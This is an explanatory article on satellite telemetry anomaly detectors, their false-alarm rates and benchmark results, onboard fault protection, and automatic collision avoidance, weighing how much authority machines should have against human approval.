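# Human or machine decisions after an AI alarm in satellites, missile warning and other critical infrastructure

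## What does an anomaly detector report, and who acts on it?

An anomaly detector is software that compares incoming measurements with a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when the two differ. Engineers use it where machines produce more readings than people can watch. A satellite sends down thousands of measurements of its condition, from battery voltages to the friction in its moving parts. Missile-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect launches and work out where the missiles are going. Missile-defence systems track incoming missiles and try to shoot them down. Industrial infrastructure, such as power grids, waterworks and chemical plants, depends on sensors and controllers whose readings can show a failing pump or an intruder in the network. In all of these settings, an alarm raises the question of whether the machine may respond by itself or must wait for a person.

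### From measurement to action

Suppose a satellite's battery normally warms to about 19 °C and cools to about 11 °C on every orbit, but today it has not cooled below 16 °C. A sensor measures the temperature, and the satellite radios it to the ground with the rest of its telemetry, the stream of readings about its own health. Software turns the readings into an anomaly score, a number for how far the battery's behaviour departs from normal. If the score passes a threshold, an alarm appears on an engineer's screen. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test built from the records of real European Space Agency (ESA) missions. It requires algorithms to give a yes or a no, because engineers in a control room cannot tell from a continuous score alone which readings deserve their attention.

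An anomaly detector raises an alarm but doesn't identify the cause or prescribe a response. A person or a machine must then diagnose the problem. If the alarm is for a high temperature, the heater may have stuck on, a battery cell may be failing, the satellite may be getting more sun than usual, or the thermometer may be wrong. The next step is to choose a response, such as continuing to watch, switching off the heater, shutting down an instrument, or putting the whole satellite into safe mode, a minimal and stable state in which it waits for instructions. The last step is execution, when the hardware carries out the command. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) describes the traditional arrangement, in which engineers inspect the reading behind each alarm, determine whether it is an anomaly and decide what to do. The debate over machine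 authority is about who should diagnose the problem, choose the response and carry it out.

Diagnosing an anomaly requires different knowledge from detecting it. *Detecting and Classifying Spacecraft Anomalies into Operational Categories Using Artificial Intelligence* (Qian, DeJong and colleagues, 2025), from the Canadian satellite operations software company Calian, sorts anomalies by root cause, effect on the mission, severity and the recovery they require. Software can learn to do this from labelled examples, but a new kind of fault has none when it first appears, and engineers often revise the categories as they come to understand it. Martínez Heras and Donati observe that first-time anomalies are generally the ones that disturb operations most. Much of the diagnostic work is also manual. Military Aerospace's *Aerospace, Google apply AI to satellite anomaly detection for LEO constellations*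 describes operators comparing data from separate systems by hand to find out whether a signal reflects a real fault or a passing condition.

### Fixed limits and learned models

The oldest kind of detector is a fixed limit. Engineers set an upper and a lower value for a reading, and the software raises an alarm when the reading crosses either one. Many control centres use two pairs of limits, a soft pair for warnings and a hard pair for readings that need attention, and they may change the values according to what the spacecraft is doing. The method is fast, needs little computation and is easy to explain, and Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that it works well in surprisingly many situations. Many spacecraft monitoring systems still rely on it, according to *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026).

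A fixed limit can miss a reading that is wrong but not extreme. If a battery's upper limit is 25 °C, readings between 16 and 20 °C will never set off the alarm, even if they are abnormal. Martínez Heras and Donati report that friction in one of the Venus Express probe's reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn the spacecraft) rose in 2010 without crossing its limit. Engineers caught it only because they were already watching the wheels closely. Readings that nobody has set a limit for go unchecked, and some limits set off alarms at predictable times. One receiver setting went outside its limits at the start and end of every radio contact, so each contact produced two expected alarms.

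A learned model replaces the fixed value with a record of past behaviour. The method that Martínez Heras and Donati built for ESA is simple enough to follow by hand. It cuts each reading's history into equal periods, for example one orbit each, and summarises every period by four numbers: the average, the standard deviation (how much the reading varied), the maximum and the minimum. The distance between two periods X and Y is then

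d(X, Y) = √[(avg(X) − avg(Y))² + (std(X) − std(Y))² + (max(X) − max(Y))² + (min(X) − min(Y))²]

For the imaginary battery, a normal orbit might have an average of 15, a standard deviation of 3, a maximum of 19 and a minimum of 11. Today's figures are 18, 1, 20 and 16, a distance of about 6.2 from normal. That distance is large only if normal orbits differ little from one another, so the method compares the new period's distance from its nearest neighbours with how tightly those neighbours cluster. It produces a value between 0 and 1, which its designers interpret as the probability that the behaviour is new. They run the calculation with 10, 20 and 30 neighbours and keep the lowest value to reduce false alarms.

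The learned method was tested on a fault that engineers already knew about. In 2009, the gap between the temperatures at which a thermostat on XMM-Newton, ESA's X-ray telescope, opened and closed began to shrink. For about two months the readings stayed inside their limits, and at first they were further inside than healthy ones. The fixed-limit alarm went off on 13 July, when the temperature fell to 21.25 degrees. The learned method, run later on the old data with January to March as its example of normal behaviour, found unusual behaviour two months before the alarm. This is good evidence that fixed limits can miss the early signs of a fault, but weaker evidence for the learned method, because a test on one known fault doesn't show how many healthy readings the same settings would have flagged.

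Newer systems are more elaborate but follow the same pattern. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (2025), by Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a detector that has checked more than 1,000 readings on two radar satellites since 2022. It compares each 90-minute window with two models, one covering the past year and updated weekly, the other covering the past month and updated daily. A single odd window does not get high priority, because the windows overlap and a real deviation should show up in several neighbouring ones. The detector processes archived data once a day, so it can help engineers with a slow deterioration but could not trigger a response within seconds. Other designs use neural networks to forecast the next values, and *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) describes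 growing use of such prediction-based methods.

### Why unusual does not mean broken

Martínez Heras and Donati set out to build an anomaly detector but concluded that they could not. They called their tool a novelty detector instead, because it can establish only that a behaviour does not resemble any in its set of known behaviours. ESA's *Novelty Detection* page describes the output as "What is happening today in parameter P never happened before". A novel behaviour usually points to a fault, but it may also be a new kind of normal behaviour.

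Anomaly detectors have trouble with planned events, which can look just like anomalies. Kotowski and colleagues define an anomaly as a change that is atypical, rare, unplanned and unwanted. A rare nominal event is just as unusual, but operators expected or ordered it. A reset, for example, is an anomaly unless engineers commanded it. In three and a half years of telemetry from one ESA mission, the annotators marked 613 rare nominal events and only 31 anomalies. According to the benchmark's documentation, when a new kind of planned event first occurs, there is usually no way to tell it from an anomaly without prior expert knowledge. ESA's engineers therefore accept one false alarm for each new kind of event, provided that the software does not repeat it. None of the 20 algorithms shortlisted for the benchmark could explicitly learn to avoid such repeats. DLR had the same problem with manoeuvres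 and maintenance work, and it now lets engineers reclassify such detections so that fewer of them recur.

The warm battery could also be a planned event. Perhaps a colleague ordered a heater test and the detector had no access to the command log. Giving the software that log would help it recognize the test, but would not settle whether somebody is attacking the satellite. An intruder who sends a valid command to the heater produces much the same temperature curve as a heater that has stuck on. Telling the two apart requires records that a battery model never receives, such as who sent the command and from where. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026), a survey of security for very small satellites, reviews studies of power, heat and orientation data separately from work on cyber intrusions. It notes that those studies did not specifically address intrusions, though their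 methods may be useful there. An anomaly score cannot provide attribution, which means establishing whether an event was a fault, a natural effect or an attack, and who was behind it.

Four terms describe how far to trust an alarm. A false positive, or false alarm, is an alarm when nothing that matters is wrong. Precision is the share of alarms that are true. Recall is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm. The base rate is how common real anomalies are among the cases the software checks. Lowering the threshold for the battery alarm would catch more real faults but usually also cause more false alarms. Kotowski and colleagues weighted precision above recall because false alarms take time to resolve and discourage operators from using the system.

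### Degrees of human control

With a human in the loop, the software cannot act until a person approves. It may trace the warm battery to its heater and recommend switching the heater off, but the heater stays on until an engineer agrees. With a human on the loop, the software switches the heater off by itself while an engineer watches and can stop it or turn the heater back on. How useful this supervision is depends on whether the engineer can reach the satellite, and a given ground station has contact with a satellite in low orbit for only a few minutes at a time. It also depends on how many satellites the engineer is watching. Roboticists call that number "fan out", and *Autonomy On Orbit*, by Kratos, a company that sells satellite ground systems, applies the term to fleets.

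An autonomous action is one that the system takes without a person approving that particular case. Switching off the heater without such approval is autonomous even if an engineer is watching. A pre-authorised action is an autonomous action that people have approved in advance, for stated conditions and within stated limits. For the battery, the operators might have written a rule months earlier that if the temperature fails to fall below 16 °C on two consecutive orbits, the system switches the heater off once, changes nothing else, and reports at the next contact. The operators would then have made their judgment before the event, for a whole class of cases. A system free to work out its own remedy, such as turning the satellite away from the Sun, would be acting without that earlier approval. Advance approval does not make the detection more accurate. Lasserre, an executive at the satellite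 company Loft Orbital, said in a discussion reported by Kratos that people will always set the conditions and the model will flag when they may have been met, but that false positives and false negatives will still occur.

Most of this matters little if the worst outcome is a cold battery for one orbit. A decision matters more when its effects are hard to reverse, when they fall on others, or when someone could read it as hostile. An engineer can turn a heater back on, but may not be able to reconnect a battery that the software has disconnected. If the satellite carries a missile-warning sensor, shutting the sensor down to protect the battery leaves a gap in the warning coverage that others rely on. If the software moves the satellite, the operator of a nearby satellite may wonder why. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical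 American early-warning satellite that dodges an approaching object on its own, and asks whether a machine should have the authority to make a manoeuvre that could set off an international crisis.

Decisions that don't involve weapons can also have serious consequences. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. According to an August 2026 essay in The Space Review, it does not cover decisions about allocation, which are likely to include many of the choices made in a crisis. Operators of large satellite networks already face such choices, including whose traffic to slow when power runs short and how aggressively to respond to suspected interference. According to another essay in The Space Review, these choices are increasingly written into models and policies rather than checklists for staff.

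There are three main positions on who should diagnose a problem, choose a response and carry it out. The first is that AI should do only routine work, such as sorting telemetry and drafting recommendations. Military Aerospace's *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations* describes a prototype that works this way, with operators judging the software's advice and deciding how to respond. The second is that machines should act alone within limits that people have approved beforehand, as The Space Review's essay on authority proposes for military spacecraft. The third is that scale and speed require broad autonomy, with people setting the rules and supervising. *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations*, by Halliwell, a former satellite executive who now invests in space companies, supports this position. So do the engineers on a panel that SatNews (2026) covered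 under the claim that the human in the loop has become a liability.

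## How often are the alarms false?

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it rarely makes a mistake, because real faults are so uncommon. An imaginary satellite illustrates the arithmetic. It reports 1,000 parameters (individual readings, such as the temperature of one battery), and software checks each of them every half hour, or 48 times a day. In 0.1% of the checks on normal readings, the software wrongly raises an alarm. This share is its false-positive rate. The software makes 48,000 checks a day, so it raises 48 false alarms a day and 1,440 in 30 days. Suppose that the satellite has one real anomaly a month and that the software catches 90% of such anomalies. It then raises an average of 0.9 true alarms a month, and its precision is

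0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,440) ≈ 0.0006, or about 0.06%

Engineers would have to go through about 1,600 false alarms for each real one.

Even if the software caught every real anomaly, its precision would rise only to 0.07%. For half of the alarms to be true, it could raise no more than one false alarm in every 1.6 million checks. The same software would have about half the precision on a satellite that broke down half as often.

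DLR has this problem with real satellites. Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer (2023), in *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations*, point out that one false alarm per parameter per year comes to around 30 a day for 10,000 parameters. If each parameter were checked every half hour, that would be one false alarm in about 17,500 checks, much better than the imaginary detector. Each of the GRACE Follow-On satellites that DLR operates has around 80,000 parameters, although it doesn't transmit all of them continuously. Schlag and colleagues conclude that a detector for spacecraft needs a false-positive rate very close to zero, but shouldn't miss disproportionately many anomalies to achieve it.

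### How merging changes the count

The arithmetic above treats every flagged check as a separate alarm, but an engineer would see the 48 checks flagged when a manoeuvre disturbs 12 parameters for two hours as one event. If one such disturbance caused all 48 false flags each day, merging them would leave 30 false alarms a month and raise the precision to about 3%. If the flags fell at random on unrelated parameters, merging neighbouring flags within each parameter would change almost nothing, because each parameter would have only one or two a month.

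Merging flags from the whole satellite can make a bad detector look perfect. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) join detections less than six hours apart, a limit that reflects advice from satellite operations centres. On the imaginary satellite, 48 false flags are scattered over each day, so the average gap is half an hour. The six-hour rule would join the entire month into one alarm that includes the real anomaly. Precision counted by alarm would then be 100%, even though engineers couldn't tell from the alarm when to look. A precision figure therefore means little without the rule for counting alarms and some measure of how much normal time they cover.

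### The European Space Agency's benchmark

The benchmark that Kotowski and colleagues published in 2024 is the baseline for later work. It uses two missions, with 76 and 100 parameters and more than 1.5 billion data points in total. Detectors have to find anomalies in 58 parameters of the first mission and 47 of the second, and can use the others as background information. The team looked for missions whose anomalies were difficult to detect with fixed limits, so the test is probably harder than ordinary telemetry. The team left out a third mission because its few anomalies were too easy to find and its records had too many gaps. To protect the missions' identities, the team stretched each timeline by an undisclosed factor, so nobody can calculate the true number of false alarms per day from the results.

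Labelling the data took several rounds. ESA's anomaly reports gave only approximate times, named a small fraction of the affected parameters, and often left out familiar anomalies and planned events. Machine-learning specialists therefore searched the whole record with help from spacecraft engineers and marked each event separately in every parameter it affected. They then ran detection algorithms to find events people had missed, and corrected the labels. Kotowski and colleagues accept that some mistakes remain. If a future detector finds a real anomaly that was never labelled, the benchmark will count it as a false alarm.

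The scoring works by event. Each labelled event counts once, however long it lasts, and a detector gets credit if any part of its alarm overlaps the event. Precision then includes a correction for detectors that flag too much:

corrected precision = [events caught ÷ (events caught + false alarms)] × share of normal time left unflagged

A detector that flagged every moment would catch every event in one continuous alarm, but its corrected precision would be zero because it would leave no normal time unflagged. The formula does not penalise repeated alarms for the same event, which a separate measure covers. In one of the Mission 2 tests, the best-scoring detector raised between four and five alarms for each event it caught, so operators would have received far more alarms than its precision of 0.951 suggests.

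### The trade between false alarms and missed events

The team tested the detectors on all the parameters and on a small set from each mission. On Mission 1's small set of six parameters, five classical methods caught between 55% and 75% of the events, but all had a precision below 0.001. The methods were principal components, a histogram method, nearest neighbours, and two versions of isolation forest, which looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest. Kotowski and colleagues attribute the false alarms to noise and to changes in how often the satellite recorded its readings. The team mostly used default or recommended settings, so the results fairly represent off-the-shelf methods but are weaker evidence of what careful tuning could achieve.

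Telemanom, a neural network designed by NASA engineers, did much better. It forecasts the next few values of each parameter from the previous 250 and raises an alarm when the measurements differ too much from the forecast. The version adapted for ESA, Telemanom-ESA, had a precision of 0.148 and a recall of 0.894. A "pruned" version, which ignores forecast errors below a minimum size, raised precision to 0.999 but lowered recall to 0.424.

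Telemanom-ESA caught about 59 of the test's roughly 65 events, with up to 340 false alarms. The pruned version caught about 28 and can't have raised any false alarms, since a single one would have reduced its precision to about 0.97. Pruning removed all the false alarms and about half of the correct detections because both the noise and many of the events had produced only small forecast errors.

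Kotowski and colleagues rank detectors by the F0.5 score, which combines precision and recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The 0.5 means that recall counts half as much as precision in the score, in keeping with the engineers' view that false alarms put people off using a detector. The pruned version scores 0.786 and the unpruned version 0.178. An operator for whom missed faults are more serious could choose a higher weight for recall. If recall counted three times as much as precision, the unpruned version would score 0.59 and the pruned version 0.45. The team admits that it is hard to choose a weight objectively, and took 0.5 from an earlier NASA paper as a reasonable starting point.

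### Why planned events dominate Mission 2

Rare nominal events account for 613 of the 644 labelled events in Mission 2. The mission's operators carried out many special operations, which the labelling team identified from the mission plan, where they were listed with their start and end times. Each kind of operation visibly changes the telemetry, so the team labelled it even though nothing was wrong. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that "rare" is a slightly misleading name for these events.

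Because the benchmark's algorithms cannot explicitly tell these events from anomalies, the main results count both as correct detections. The team also published scores for anomalies alone, which leave the planned events out of the count altogether. The two sets of scores are sometimes very different:

| Test | Detector | Precision, all events | Recall, all events | Precision, anomalies only | Recall, anomalies only |
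|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 parameters | Telemanom-ESA | 0.148 | 0.894 | 0.074 | 0.931 |
| Mission 1, 6 parameters | Telemanom-ESA, pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.999 | 0.862 |
| Mission 1, all parameters | Telemanom-ESA, pruned | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.032 | 0.909 |
| Mission 2, 11 parameters | Windowed isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mission 2, 11 parameters | Telemanom-ESA, pruned | 0.978 | 0.540 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
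| Mission 2, all parameters | Telemanom-ESA, pruned | 0.058 | 0.964 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

For Mission 1's small set, the separate scores for anomalies and planned events make the pruned detector look better. It caught 25 of the 29 anomalies, only two fewer than the unpruned version, so most of what it missed was planned events, which operators would not have wanted alarms for. Even if its roughly three detections of planned events count as false alarms, about 89% of its alarms were true. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence for trusting a detector, though it concerns six parameters on one satellite.

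The Mission 2 results show that the main scores can be misleading. The windowed isolation forest had the best result of any detector on the small set of parameters, yet it found none of the anomalies. It had learned to find manoeuvres and other planned operations, which cause large and sudden changes. The test contained only four anomalies, so this is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere. On the full set of parameters, some detectors caught all nine anomalies in the test, but no detector's precision was above 0.001.

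### Results from 2026

The best scores on the full sets of parameters have risen a great deal since 2024. In September 2026, Alcarria and colleagues reported a precision of 0.852 and a recall of 0.408 on Mission 1, and a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.621 on Mission 2. Their F0.5 scores were 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2, compared with 0.061 and 0.241 for the best detectors in the original benchmark. An earlier industrial system scored 0.424 and 0.882, so the new method is better on Mission 1 and worse on Mission 2. These comparisons are rough because the new method trains on one month of data and is tested on the next, while the older results come from a single split of the record.

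The method uses a different detector for each mission. Mission 1's readings are fairly steady, so a neural network learns to compress and reconstruct short stretches of them and flags those it reconstructs badly. Mission 2's readings move between several distinct states, so the software groups similar readings and flags those that are far from any group or have few close neighbours. Every month, the software adjusts the alarm threshold to the most extreme 2% of scores, moving it by no more than 5% at a time. The method needs no labelled examples, which makes it practical for a new satellite.

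The researchers chose a detector for each mission after examining its complete record, which the operators of a new satellite could not do. They suggest choosing after a short trial period instead, but the reported scores don't measure how well that would work. The detector for Mission 2 flagged about a fifth of the normal readings, which were merged into far fewer alarms. The detector for Mission 1 missed 59% of the events. Alcarria and colleagues compare their results with the benchmark's scores for all events and give no separate figures for anomalies, so some of the detected events may again be planned manoeuvres.

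*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, a July 2026 study, reports even better figures for one neural network, with a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.627 on Mission 1's full set of parameters, but its tables contain errors. The results for another network, a graph convolutional network, are identical to four decimal places for Mission 1's full set and Mission 2's small set, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. Several F0.5 scores don't follow from the precision and recall printed beside them. Accuracy, as the study defines it, can never exceed precision, yet the study lists an accuracy of 0.96 next to a precision of 0.57. The safest finding is that every method did poorly on Mission 2's full set of parameters, which agrees with the original benchmark. The best precision on that set was 0.24.

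### ATHMoS in daily use

Benchmarks replay old data, but engineers at the German Space Operations Center have used DLR's detector, the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System (ATHMoS), since 2022. ATHMoS first discards stretches of data with gaps and spaces the remaining readings evenly in time. It then sorts the parameters into continuous ones, such as a temperature or voltage, and discrete ones, such as an on/off switch. For continuous parameters, it also makes a smoothed copy of the signal and treats the difference between the copy and the original as noise.

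Next, the software cuts each parameter's history into 90-minute windows, each about as long as one low orbit. A new window starts every 30 minutes, so a year gives about 17,500. For each window, the software calculates a set of statistics, or features, from the original signal, the smoothed copy and the noise. Nobody has labelled the history, so it may contain old faults. To avoid treating these as normal, the software removes any behaviour that appears in fewer than 1% of the windows.

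ATHMoS compares each new window with its nearest neighbours in the history and scores it from 0 to 100%. A score above 90% counts as unusual, but the software gives the detection high priority only if three consecutive windows score above 90%. Schlag and colleagues chose three because every half hour of data appears in three windows. The rule is good at removing brief noise but much less useful against planned events, because a manoeuvre that lasts an hour or two can disturb all three windows. Neighbouring windows also share data, so their false flags are not independent. If they were, and 0.1% of windows were falsely flagged, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion.

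The long-term model covers the past year, so it includes seasonal changes, such as those caused by the satellite's changing position relative to the Sun. The short-term model covers the past month and helps the software recognise slow trends. If a battery has been ageing gradually, its readings may differ from last year's but resemble last month's, so an engineer needn't treat them as an emergency.

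Helmsauer and colleagues report that ATHMoS found all the relevant anomalies in the period they analysed, and that it worked especially well for most temperatures and voltages. Other parameters caused many false alarms:

- Smooth, repeating signals, such as the satellite's position, set off alarms because the original smoothing method distorted them at the edges of the data. A different method almost eliminated these alarms.
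- Switches and status flags often change on a schedule that has nothing to do with the satellite's orbit, so a normal change can look strange in a 90-minute window. DLR plans to use 24-hour windows for them.
- Counters rise steadily and sometimes reset to zero, and smoothing distorted them too. The software now looks at the size of their jumps and how long they stay constant.
- Fuel consumption should only ever increase, but noise in the sensors makes the reading wobble. The software now allows for small movements of this kind.

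Many of the false alarms thus came from the way the software processed the data, and better engineering reduced them. False alarms caused by manoeuvres and maintenance are harder to reduce. Once an engineer has marked such an alarm as harmless and someone has verified the new label, the short-term model learns from it the following night and the long-term model the following weekend. This works only if similar events have happened often enough, so the software goes on raising alarms for very rare ones. DLR is developing a tool to compare new detections with those that engineers have already dismissed. A fault that the detector misses can also enter the training data as normal behaviour, and DLR plans to let engineers mark such periods as anomalies.

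The software's three years of use are better evidence that it is helpful than a benchmark would be, but they don't show how often its alarms are false. Helmsauer and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate or how many anomalies the software found. They say their main aim now is to reduce false positives.

### What an alarm can justify

An alarm can be very informative and still probably be false. On the imaginary satellite, a check picked at random has one chance in 1.44 million of containing the month's anomaly. A flagged check has about one chance in 1,600, which is 900 times as high. It therefore makes sense for engineers to look at the 48 flagged checks each day before the other 47,952, and to start with the highest scores. DLR uses ATHMoS this way. The software picks out what is unusual, and the engineers interpret it and decide what to do.

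The same odds are a poor reason to take a disruptive action. If the software switched off the affected equipment after every alarm, it would switch off healthy equipment 1,440 times a month to catch a fault about once. The best recent detectors are far more precise, but at a precision of 0.852 roughly one alarm in seven is still false, and some of the true alarms may concern a manoeuvre that the operators ordered. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do. A high anomaly score doesn't settle the question, because equipment can behave unusually without being faulty.

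### Will better detectors remove the problem?

Someone who favours more automation could reply that all this describes immature software, and that is partly true. The best F0.5 score on all of Mission 1's parameters rose from 0.061 to 0.700 in two years, and DLR eliminated whole categories of false alarm by changing how it processed the data. A decision can also depend on more than one detector. If a second test on the imaginary satellite let through 1% of the false alarms and 90% of the true ones, precision would rise from 0.06% to about 5%. A third test of the same quality would raise it to about 83%.

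That calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent, but on a satellite they often won't be. A manoeuvre can change the satellite's temperature, power supply and pointing all at once, so three detectors that monitor these readings may all raise the same false alarm. A test that uses other information, such as the mission plan, would be more useful. Access to commands doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. Kotowski and colleagues gave Telemanom-ESA the most relevant commands in the tests on all parameters, and even the pruned version's precision was only 0.050 on Mission 1 and 0.058 on Mission 2. The software could use the commands in its forecasts, but it had no way to record that a certain kind of event was harmless.

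Improvements on a few parameters may also disappear when a detector has to monitor the whole satellite. Kotowski and colleagues trained the pruned detector on all of Mission 1's parameters and then tested it on the same six as before. Its precision was 0.043, compared with 0.999 when it was trained on only those six. More parameters create more chances for false detections, which the researchers found often spread from one parameter to others connected with it.

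A detector that overcame these difficulties would still be hard to certify, because there are so few real anomalies to test it on. A detector that misses half of all anomalies has a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four in Mission 2's test. Operators can measure false alarms more easily, since normal data are plentiful, but only for the kinds of planned event that have already happened. A new manoeuvre or instrument can cause a kind of false alarm that no earlier test included.

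## What do satellites already do without asking?

Engineers are wary of letting a machine-learning detector shut down equipment, but they have let spacecraft act on simpler alarms for decades. Contact with a satellite in low orbit is brief, and a radio signal from a probe near Pluto takes more than four hours to reach Earth, so some faults could destroy a spacecraft before anyone on the ground knew. Thousands of satellites now steer around other objects without waiting for approval, and these maneuvers affect other operators too.

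### Fault protection and safe mode

Onboard fault protection is software that checks for a list of dangerous conditions and carries out a prepared response to each one. Engineers usually divide its work into detection, isolation and recovery. Suppose a satellite's battery voltage drops. The software compares the voltage with a fixed limit, and normally waits for several low readings in a row so that one bad measurement doesn't trigger a response. It then tries to isolate the fault, for instance by switching off an instrument that is drawing too much current. To recover, it may start a spare unit so the mission can continue.

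If the software can't find the cause, or the first remedy fails, it puts the satellite into safe mode. The satellite turns its solar panels towards the Sun and shuts down everything it can survive without. This protects it against many different faults, so the software doesn't need to identify the fault first. Engineers can diagnose it later from the ground. They wrote and tested the rules before launch, which makes safe mode a pre-authorised action.

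False alarms that trigger safe mode are tolerable because engineers can usually reverse it with a few commands, and the main loss is the satellite's own work. A satellite that wrongly entered safe mode once a year and lost three days each time would lose less than 1% of its working life. That is a small loss to accept for surviving a fault that could end the mission. False alarms still have to be rare, because a detector that produced 48 a day, like the imaginary one above, would keep the satellite in safe mode permanently.

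On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer was overloaded by compressing old data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. Fault protection switched to the backup computer and put the probe into safe mode, and controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes. A timing flaw in the commands they had sent caused the overload, and nothing on board had broken. Each exchange of messages took about nine hours, and normal science did not resume until 7 July. The team lost about 30 observations, none of them essential.

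An interruption during the flyby could have made the mission miss its only close look at Pluto, so the team had given the software different instructions for those days. If a fault occurred, the software was to fix what it could and rejoin the schedule instead of entering safe mode and contacting Earth. Safe mode also does more harm when other people depend on the satellite, as they do for missile warning.

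### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

When a satellite moves to avoid a collision, it changes an orbit that other operators are trying to predict. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the largest user of automatic avoidance. It has more than 11,000 satellites, about two-thirds of all active satellites in low Earth orbit, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after dangerous Starlink close approaches*.

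Radars measure where satellites and pieces of debris are, and operators can publish an ephemeris, a table of a satellite's expected positions over the coming days. Neither source is exact, so each prediction should come with a covariance, a set of numbers that describes how large the error may be in each direction. A US Space Force squadron compares the predictions every eight hours to find pairs of objects that will pass close to each other. If it finds one, it issues a conjunction data message, a warning that describes the predicted approach.

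The next step is to calculate the probability of collision. If the error is the same in every direction and much larger than the objects themselves, the probability is roughly

P ≈ (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is their predicted miss distance, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in that prediction. If R is 10 metres, σ is 100 metres and d is 300 metres, the probability is about 0.000056, or 1 in 18,000.

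The software compares this figure with a threshold. In a filing of 1 July 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses its satellites in the United States, SpaceX (2026) gave its threshold as 3 in 10 million and the industry standard as 1 in 10,000. A Starlink satellite would therefore move in the example above, while a satellite following the industry standard would not. With the same R and σ, the Starlink satellite would move for any predicted miss of less than about 440 metres, compared with about 280 metres under the industry standard.

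If the figure is above the threshold, the satellite fires its thrusters and changes its orbit slightly. It does this without waiting to coordinate with the other object's operator, according to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026). SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths and updates them every hour.

The probability of collision is calculated from the two orbits and their uncertainty. It is not a learned anomaly score, and it can be high even when a satellite is working perfectly. It depends heavily on the quality of the tracking. If σ in the example fell from 100 metres to 50, the probability would drop to about 1 in 3 billion, although the predicted miss would still be 300 metres. Very bad tracking can lower it too. With a σ of 10 kilometres, the probability would be only 1 in 2 million, because the objects' possible positions would be spread over a much larger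 area. A low probability can therefore mean either that the objects are far apart or that their positions are poorly known. SpaceX also moves satellites based on predicted miss distance, which should catch some of the poorly tracked cases.

Other operators make similar calculations but keep people involved. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, cites ESA's own account that several teams typically start preparing a manoeuvre when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, writes instead that ESA uses machine learning to predict collisions and adjusts orbits automatically. ESA's account is the better evidence, and the agency's research on automating the process may explain the confusion.

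### Why most manoeuvres are unnecessary in hindsight

SpaceX reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. That was 39% more than the 148,696 in the previous six months, according to Pultarova (2026) in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Ten satellites belonging to other operators accounted for 13,541 of the latest manoeuvres. A Chinese satellite caused the most, at 1,809.

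If every manoeuvre had removed a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, all of them together would have averted

207,152 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.06 expected collisions

That is about one collision every eight years. The true rate is probably higher, because many of the risks must have been well above the threshold. If one manoeuvre in ten had removed a risk of 1 in 10,000, those alone would have averted about two collisions in six months. But some of the manoeuvres triggered by miss distance may have removed a risk below the threshold. SpaceX's filing doesn't give the probability behind each manoeuvre, so outsiders can't work out the total.

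At the threshold, satellites would make about 3.3 million manoeuvres for every collision they avoided. As an alarm, the policy would have a precision of 0.00003%, about 2,000 times worse than the imaginary telemetry detector's. It can still be sensible, provided a collision is at least a few million times as bad as a manoeuvre. A small course correction uses a little propellant, while a collision could destroy both satellites and leave debris that threatens others for years. Operators also can't wait for better measurements, which might show that the two objects were going to miss each other anyway, because by then it could be too late to move.

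According to Infobae, Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international association for space safety, told Space.com that uncertain predictions often make satellites dodge objects that pose no real threat, which uses fuel and shortens their working lives. A manoeuvre also interrupts the satellite's work and makes earlier predictions of its path obsolete, so it can create new close approaches.

Automatic avoidance doesn't remove all the risk either. Infobae quotes Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, as saying that each manoeuvre leaves a collision probability of about one in a million, so a million manoeuvres leave a combined risk that the operator cannot eliminate. By his figures, the expected number of collisions would be one. That probability is higher than the threshold at which SpaceX moves a satellite, so it is better treated as an illustration than a measurement,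 but his argument holds for any small risk left after each manoeuvre. Lewis praises SpaceX's work but expects an active satellite in a constellation to be involved in a collision eventually.

### When both satellites can move

Calculating a collision probability doesn't settle which satellite should give way. Suppose two satellites are due to pass with a height difference of 50 metres. If both operators raise their satellites' orbits by 500 metres, the difference will still be 50 metres, although either manoeuvre alone would have worked.

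Starlink and OneWeb, a competing satellite internet company, faced this problem in the spring of 2021. A OneWeb satellite was climbing to its working orbit through the altitudes that Starlink uses, and the US military warned both companies of a close approach. According to OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, the warning predicted that the satellites would pass less than 60 metres apart, with a 1.3% chance of collision. He told reporters that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system so that OneWeb could steer its satellite out of the way. In his view, an automated system could not replace coordination.

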